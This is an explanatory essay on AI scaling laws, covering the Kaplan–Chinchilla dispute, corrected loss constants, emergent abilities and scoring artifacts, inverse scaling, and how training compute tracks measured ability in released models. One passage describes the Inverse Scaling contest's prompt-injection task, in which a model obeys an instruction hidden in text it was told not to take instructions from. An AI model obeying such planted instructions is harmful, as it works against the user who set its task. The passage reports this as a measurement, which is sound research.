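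Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's fit was wrong because of the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments made to a model during training. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which was that Kaplan's parameter counts left out the embedding layers. These layers hold about half the parameters of a 20-million-parameter model, but almost none of a very large one's. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with computing power than it does. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate Kaplan's small models, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent for that growth of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of about 0.5.

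Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to look for the causes. On one dataset, Kaplan's setup gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the computation in the final layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training lowered it to 0.60. Also tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, matching Chinchilla. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference.

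These small bookkeeping and tuning errors in small models helped to misdirect some of the most expensive training runs of the time when researchers extrapolated the results to large models.

### The loss formula

The third method in the Chinchilla study fitted a formula for the loss of any model from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can always know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these values for the two large models:

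| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Having a quarter of Gopher's parameters costs Chinchilla about 0.03, but the additional text saves it almost 0.09.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results by reading the position and color of each dot on a chart, and found that the formula with the published constants fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on a number in the trillions, this rounding raises Chinchilla's data term from 0.142 to 0.163.

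The fitting program had also stopped before finding the best constants, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the program starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of guesses at the constants, improves each one, and keeps the best. Stopping early also made the team's confidence intervals too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

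The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the published formula. Chinchilla had used 20, based on the other two methods, so the correction supports the model and its main lesson. The corrected formula also implies that a model with the best split between parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

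The correction also raised the estimated floor, the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction. Chinchilla's distance from that floor falls from about 0.25 under the published constants to about 0.16 under the corrected ones, a drop of more than a third with no change to the model. Nobody has observed the floor, and researchers infer it from the way the curve bends, so any claim about how much loss is left to remove depends heavily on the fit.

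### What ten times the compute buys

The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss because more scale can remove it. At the best split between parameters and tokens, it is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.15 with the published constants. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the corrected constants, the exponent is about −0.18, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a third, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

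Kaplan's curve looks far worse. Its exponent is −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

Most of the gap arises because the two curves describe different quantities. Kaplan's curve describes the total loss and has no floor, even though part of that loss can't be eliminated. If a small model has a loss of 3, Chinchilla's published floor of 1.69 means that only 1.31 is reducible. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the 1.31, or about 0.39, which is 13% of the total loss and close to Kaplan's 11%. Pearce and Song confirmed this with a fuller simulation. When they fitted Kaplan's type of curve to small models generated from Chinchilla's formula, they got an exponent of −0.066 to −0.069. Kaplan's own exponent was −0.057 before an adjustment for how much text the model processes at each step.

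The two curves agree reasonably well for small models but diverge at larger scales. Chinchilla has only about 0.25 of reducible loss left, so ten times the compute would lower its total loss by less than 4%. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because half of it is less than the irreducible loss.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off eventually. They calculated that two of their scaling laws would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that models might by then have extracted most of the reliable information in text. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times that much compute.

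### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the smoothness of these curves distracts from how quickly the required resources grow. In Kaplan's chart of loss against compute, compute increases a millionfold while the loss falls from 6 to 3. The line looks steep because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom consider a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow that fast.

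Ord thinks better algorithms do not remove the difficulty. They reduce the resources needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor, so each level still requires the same multiple of the resources needed for the one before. He concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

The 20th power overstates the problem because it comes from Kaplan's curve, which has no floor on loss. For reducible loss, the part above the floor, the power is about 6. That is still steep, and measuring reducible loss instead of total loss does not lower the cost of the computing required.

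Small falls in loss can matter a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues suggest imagining a string of random characters added to every passage in the training text. No model could predict them, so the average loss would rise and every improvement would be a smaller percentage of it, even though the models would be just as good at predicting the real text. Ordinary writing already contains a lot that nobody could predict, such as the name of a new character in a story.

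Averaging over tokens also makes differences between models look small. If one model's loss is 0.03 per token lower than another's, it assigns the correct text of a 1,000-token passage a probability about e³⁰ (ten trillion) times as high.

Depending on the constants used, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 1% to 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes on MMLU. This fits Branwen's argument that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, though one pair of models is not enough to establish a general rule.

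Ord accepts much of this, including that the value of AI in the world may rise much faster than the technical measures do, and that developers had room to spend thousands of times more than before. His paradox concerns the cost of scaling, which can produce reliable progress even if each step costs many times more than the last.

Each tenfold increase in training FLOPs lowers loss by less than the one before. Starting from Chinchilla, three successive tenfold increases would lower it by about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. Altman's claim that intelligence equals the log of resources implies the same gain in intelligence from every tenfold increase. His claim can hold only if each further 0.01 reduction in loss brings more intelligence than the last, which may be true but cannot be established from the loss curve.

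### Very large runs, reused text and better data

The largest of the nine compute budgets in the Chinchilla experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Frontier training runs have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much. Besiroglu and colleagues report that, at that scale, the Chinchilla data are consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter being best. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues also saw their trend bend slightly at the largest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

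*Skaling* (2026) measures how well such formulas predict runs beyond the ones used to fit them. It compares Chinchilla's formula, which adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, with a new one that lets the two penalties interact, as Kaplan's did. When fitted to a full collection of runs, both formulas account for more than 99% of the variation in loss. But the Chinchilla formula's error is about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and the new formula is hardly more accurate there. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that a formula will hold for a very large one. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range rose to six times that of the new one.

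The formula also treats all tokens as equally good and assumes that they are new. Kaplan and colleagues trained models repeatedly on fixed samples to test what happens when text is limited. The loss on unseen text fell at first, then rose as the models overfitted to the sample. With a fixed amount of text, adding parameters eventually stopped helping. The team estimated that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much text to avoid a penalty in loss.

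Developers who follow Chinchilla's recommendation use up text faster. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. If developers have to repeat text to reach that total, the formula no longer strictly applies, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that made less than one pass through their data.

The rule for splitting a compute budget between model size and data holds across some changes of data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code, the best model size grew as the 0.50 and 0.53 power of compute, respectively. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters can depend on data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that the ratio should be lower when the data is better. Filtering the text can also make the curve steeper, so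 that the same increase in compute removes more of the loss. A FLOP count doesn't capture these effects, because training a given model on a trillion tokens takes the same number of FLOPs whether the text comes from textbooks or spam.

Many developers now train smaller models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. They accept a higher loss than the same training compute could achieve. By Chinchilla's published formula, a model half the optimal size needs about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss, and a model a quarter of the optimal size needs about three times as much. A high FLOP count may therefore partly reflect a decision to save money on running the model.

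### One recipe at a time

Each of these curves describes a particular way of building and training a model. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a kind of network that language researchers used before transformers. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on the later ones. A smooth curve fitted only to LSTMs, however far it was extended, would not have shown that a better design was possible, and today's curves have the same limitation.

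These experiments isolate the effect of scale by keeping the recipe fixed, but in practice developers have improved their recipes every year. The experiments therefore cannot show whether scale has been the main driver of progress. Kaplan and colleagues also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the scaling laws hold, which makes it hard to know when to trust them.

The other limitation is that loss measures only how well a model predicts text. The gains carry over to other kinds of text. Kaplan's models were trained only on web pages linked from Reddit, yet their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on those pages. But a lower loss does not improve every test result. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its unprompted writing was about as toxic as Gopher's.

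Kaplan and colleagues compared the falling loss to economic growth, which can look smooth overall while the technologies behind it change completely. They left open whether a lower loss would keep making models better at useful tasks, which can only be determined by testing models on those tasks.

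## Experiments on scale and task performance

Task scores change much less regularly with scale than loss does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues in which loss fell smoothly as models grew, while accuracy on three-digit addition jumped. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 1% of the sums correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%.

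Compute can measure progress in ability only if a lower loss also makes models better at tasks people care about. Much of the research on this link dates from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are now small and old. Its scores are out of date, but the disputes it started about how to measure and predict ability continue.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. This is a looser sense of the word than the physicists' one, because it requires nothing about what changes inside the model. The team collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

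| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with working written out | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Math word problems, with reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Telling apart the senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

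Results on the Word in Context benchmark are the best evidence for believers in scale. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, yet its score rose well above chance when Google enlarged it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so the obstacle had been scale rather than design.

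The thresholds in the table, however, depend on how the models were built and trained. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better with less compute, possibly because of better data. The ability to follow written instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP of training compute, but within months other researchers produced it with 11 billion parameters and less compute.

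### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers score answers. Exact match, a common score, gives a model full credit if every token of its answer is right and no credit otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L.

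Suppose the answers are ten tokens long, and each larger model in a family improves its accuracy per token by 15 percentage points:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount each time. Exact match barely changes at first and then jumps from 11% to 60%, though nothing unusual has happened to the model. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but their curves still look much like the published ones.

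Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true exact-match rate of 1.3% will get every question wrong on about half of all 50-question tests, so it can appear to have no ability at all.

The same arithmetic makes the scores on three-digit sums much less surprising. If every answer had three digits and the models got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The last model is also 13 times as large as the one before it, or nearly four doublings, so digit accuracy rose less per doubling in this step than in the previous one.

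Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden improvement became fairly steady when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

They also reanalyzed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. More than 92% of the claims relied on either exact match or multiple-choice grade, a score that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For the LaMDA models, the team replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They even created jumps in image-recognition networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them, by giving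 credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump but cannot show that it produced every jump. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they could not query some of the models in question, such as PaLM and Chinchilla.

Berti and colleagues think the case against emergence is weaker than it looks. Scoring arithmetic digit by digit can give high marks to an answer that is far off. A model that answers 2,724 for 4,237 + 5,487 has only one digit wrong, but the correct sum is 9,724, so it is off by 7,000. They also object that the threshold for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent is too strict. The emergence score divides the total range of a model family's results by the median gap between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, well below the threshold of 100.

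The objection about 2,724 is fair when judging arithmetic, because an answer with three of its four digits right is still wrong, but it has less force when forecasting. Counting wrong digits lets researchers see improvement in models that still fail almost every question, and then estimate when they will start getting whole answers right. The jump in usefulness is real under either score, but the smoother one can help researchers anticipate it.

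### Jumps that survive smoother scores

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, scores stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then rose. The Brier score and the probability the models gave to the right answer began to improve at the same point. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, although the models and tasks were different.

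This experiment also supports using loss as a guide to ability. Models of different sizes tended to perform alike at the same loss, whether they reached it through more parameters or more text. But developers can locate the threshold for an ability only after some model has crossed it.

The same survey describes a study by Gu and colleagues that found a jump in loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and checked how many of the facts a model learned. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the model memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold.

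Some thresholds follow from the design of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the idea that emergence is a mirage. The result shows that an ability can have a sharp threshold that is still predictable, since anyone who knows how many layers each difficulty requires can tell when a model will succeed.

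Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the disagreement. In a 2026 study summarized by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on artificial tasks such as counting, changing the random seed that sets up each run. Near the critical size, most runs either learned the task or failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose smoothly. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on which runs happened to succeed. It is unknown whether frontier models, which developers usually train only once, are equally sensitive to the seed, because the team's tests on ordinary language used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and retrained only parts of them from scratch.

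Performance appears to change more smoothly with scale in studies of large populations of models. In 2025, Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of released models on 12 benchmarks and found no sudden transitions on any of them. The curves were wavy, and on some of the harder benchmarks they declined at the largest model sizes. However, pooling so many models may hide jumps, because each model family could jump at a different size.

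The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes within single training runs, both in continuous measures and in a model's internal representations. Nobody yet knows how to tell which jumps in behavior reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

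Scale is a worse proxy for progress on tasks where performance falls as models grow than on tasks where it jumps. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested 99 entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry met the criteria for a higher prize.

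The winning tasks were easy for people. In one, the model had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, probably because they predicted the correct wording more strongly. In another, the prompt redefined a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model had to answer a question that depended on the new meaning. In a third, the model had to decide whether a bet had been worth making. In the examples given first, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost, so a model could learn to judge by the result and ignore the odds. The final question described a good bet that had lost or a bad bet that had won.

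In all of these cases, the model fails to do what the user asked. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that training on text prediction encourages some of these failures, since typical text continues in the familiar way. A lower loss would then come with worse behavior on the task.

Several of the trends soon reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still worsened steadily on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier one that resembles it, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can ignore it.

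On many of the six tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. On some tasks, changing the prompt had a bigger effect than changing the model. A single worked example stopped the decline on the other four tasks. When the examples included written-out reasoning, PaLM scored almost perfectly at every size on a logic task that had earlier shown a U-shaped curve.

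On the contest's prompt-injection task, by contrast, performance improved with scale at first and then deteriorated. The task tests whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in text after being told not to take instructions from that text. Trends in small models can therefore mislead researchers about whether larger models will do better or worse, as well as about how quickly performance will change.

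Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark it examined, 115 problems in all. The effect was very large by the usual statistical standard, but it was measured only on problems where larger models did worse, and any large set of questions will contain some of those by chance. However, the pattern recurred in four model families, which chance alone would not easily explain.

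### Predicting task scores

The most direct way to forecast a task score is to fit a curve to the scores of smaller models and extend it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's performance on coding problems. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to pay for a training run, but they assume that only scale changes.

In an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming problems solved from about 65% to about 75%. The projected share was 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. By the time CSET published these figures, record scores had passed them because people had found better ways to use existing models. Even an accurate forecast of the effect of scale could therefore have missed most of the progress.

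Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that curves predicting task scores directly from scale are often noisy. Many researchers therefore predict loss from compute with a formula like Chinchilla's, then predict the task score from the loss. Some use the loss on the task itself, which is closer to the score they want. Researchers can avoid most of the training by fitting observational scaling laws to released models from many families. They infer a few underlying factors from the models' scores, relate those factors to compute, and use them to predict performance on other tasks. This method gives them less control over what varies between models, because families differ in much besides scale.

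The second step often fails. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether each score followed a simple formula in the loss x:

score = a × e^(cx) + b

It did so on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the scores jumped, fell, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Results also differed between laboratories. One study found that scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as scale increased, while another, with more answer choices and other differences in set-up, found a clean trend on the same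 test.

The widely known 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it would be a mistake to apply it to frontier models. Some of the irregularity in the results also reflects the narrow range of models tested. A reading test that showed no trend in one study showed one in another, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The paper acknowledges that better methods might make such predictions more reliable, as happened with neural network training.

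Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, repeat the 39% figure without counting again, but their results suggest why small experiments often disappoint. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, and few researchers try so many combinations. The experiment predicted loss rather than task scores, but any error in predicted loss carries over to forecasts of task scores based on it.

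For the second step, the team relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. When the data differs, models with equal loss can have different abilities. Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

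Loss is therefore a reasonable measure of ability when a developer compares models trained on the same text, but a poor one for ranking models from different companies, which train on different and mostly secret data. Compute is a less direct measure than loss, so to the extent that it predicts ability through loss, it is unlikely to rank models from different companies any better.

### Single abilities and averages

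Some skeptics conclude that scaling laws provide almost no information about progress toward AGI. The laws describe how prediction improves with scale, but users care about new abilities, and no law describes when those appear. These skeptics argue that although more scale has brought new abilities so far, this is no reason to expect the trend to continue. If models can learn only the kinds of task represented in their training data, then at some point more data will contain no new kinds and the gains will stop.

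The common reply is that averages over many tasks are more regular than single tasks. Suppose 100 abilities each appear abruptly, at thresholds spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 abilities, so the average score climbs steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind, in which language consists of many separate skills and larger networks have room for more of them.

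The reply is sound but incomplete. It explains how a developer can be confident that the next model will be better without knowing which abilities will improve. But whether the average keeps rising steadily depends on how the thresholds are spread. If the remaining thresholds are much further apart, or if scale cannot produce some abilities at all, the average will flatten, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier rise. A rising average is also not enough to meet definitions of AGI that require every ability, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

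If no law predicts when abilities will appear, skeptics cannot predict when they will stop appearing either. In 2022, a larger model with the same basic design as GPT-3 made progress on Word in Context, a task GPT-3 had failed in 2020. The earlier failure had looked like evidence that the design had reached its limit. The largest models in 2022 still scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and their scaling curves did not show which of these tasks would improve with more compute.

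## Training compute compared with ability in released models

The experiments so far changed scale deliberately, mostly in small or old models. People who use compute to judge how close AGI is apply it to commercial models, which differ in many ways besides scale. Checking whether compute tracks ability in those models requires a measure of ability that works for both weak and strong models. A single benchmark rarely works for both because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then answer nearly every question correctly, and their scores are too similar to distinguish them.

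Researchers have built two longer-lasting measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives each model one number based on its results across 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which resembles item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but results from models tested on both an easy one and a hard one show how much the two differ in difficulty.

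Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, the same rise lifts it only from 39% to 59%. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores.

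Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no special meaning, and a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A high score also shows only that a model does well on benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

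The ECI is well suited to testing compute as a proxy because Epoch calculates it from benchmark results alone, without assuming anything about compute, release date or company. Any relation between the ECI and compute is therefore an empirical finding, except for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch inferred from their benchmark scores.

The index gets less precise near the top. A score of 99% on a benchmark reveals little about how capable a model is, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, says that most benchmarks are below that model's level, which makes its score less certain. In Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026, the 90% interval was about 3 points wide for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and more than 6 points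 wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162.5, so their order could easily be wrong.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures ability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the model itself takes. A model with a horizon of one hour usually completes tasks that take people ten minutes and usually fails tasks that take them ten hours.

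An hour of skilled work is much easier to interpret than an ECI point, though METR's tasks cover a narrower range of abilities. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

This measure is also nearly at its upper limit. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's value was "at least 16 hours". To measure higher values, METR needs longer tasks, and someone has to spend days doing each one to establish how long it takes.

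### Larger models in the same family

Compute and the ECI agree best among models that one company built in similar ways. Meta's Llama models are good for checking this because Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens. Multiplying the two by six gives the training compute, which can be compared with Epoch AI's scores:

| Family | Released | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute |
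|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | 4 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²³ | 96 to 110 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10²³ | 98 to 114 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 to 405 billion | 7 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 115 to 129 | 8 |

Across all three families, compute rose about 900-fold and the score rose by 33 points, or about 11 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The only model out of order was the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored a point lower than the 13-billion-parameter one, but both scores have intervals more than 13 points wide.

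The last step, from 70 to 405 billion parameters in Llama 3.1, took about six times the compute and brought the smallest gain, 3.5 points. This could reflect diminishing returns, or points may just be harder to gain in that part of the scoring scale.

The Llama models also show why compute is a better measure than parameter count. The smallest Llama 3.1 has about a ninth as many parameters as the largest Llama 2, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The two models therefore used nearly the same compute, and they have nearly the same score (115 and 114). The match is partly luck, because the newer model was only about a tenth of the best size for its compute by Chinchilla's rule. A better training recipe must have made up for the inefficient split between parameters and tokens.

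Other companies' models follow the same pattern. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each larger model scored higher than the last, from 87 to 119. GPT-5 scored 150, GPT-5 mini 146 and GPT-5 nano 141. There are occasional exceptions. The company Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day, and the smaller model scored slightly higher.

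### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining than GPT-4. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, the highest of any model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier, so GPT-4.5 never led the index.

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and considered this a disaster. ("3.6" was the popular name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) GPT-4.5 scores about 3 points higher than that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If he is right, the extra compute made GPT-4.5 better on average but not at coding, which was what OpenAI most needed it to do.

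Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, came from one of the largest training runs in history, which cost about $500 million by Epoch's estimate. It scored 146.9, roughly level with the leading models, including o3, which had scored 147.1 three months earlier. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so it doesn't show that Grok 4 was worse. Even o4-mini, which OpenAI offered as a small, cheap model, scored 146.4. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher than all three.

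GPT-5 is the clearest case of ability rising while training compute fell. Transformer calculated that another step as large as those between the earlier GPT models would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. It still scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI also found large gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered most at the time, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the benchmarks of that period.

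Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply by scaling post-training than by scaling pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new ways of training reasoning models made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's hypothetical example, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training give the same result as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

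OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI was losing to Anthropic at coding and lacked the time, training tasks and compute for the necessary experiments, which take longer on a big model. On this account, GPT-5's low compute resulted from a deadline and is weak evidence about the limits of scaling.

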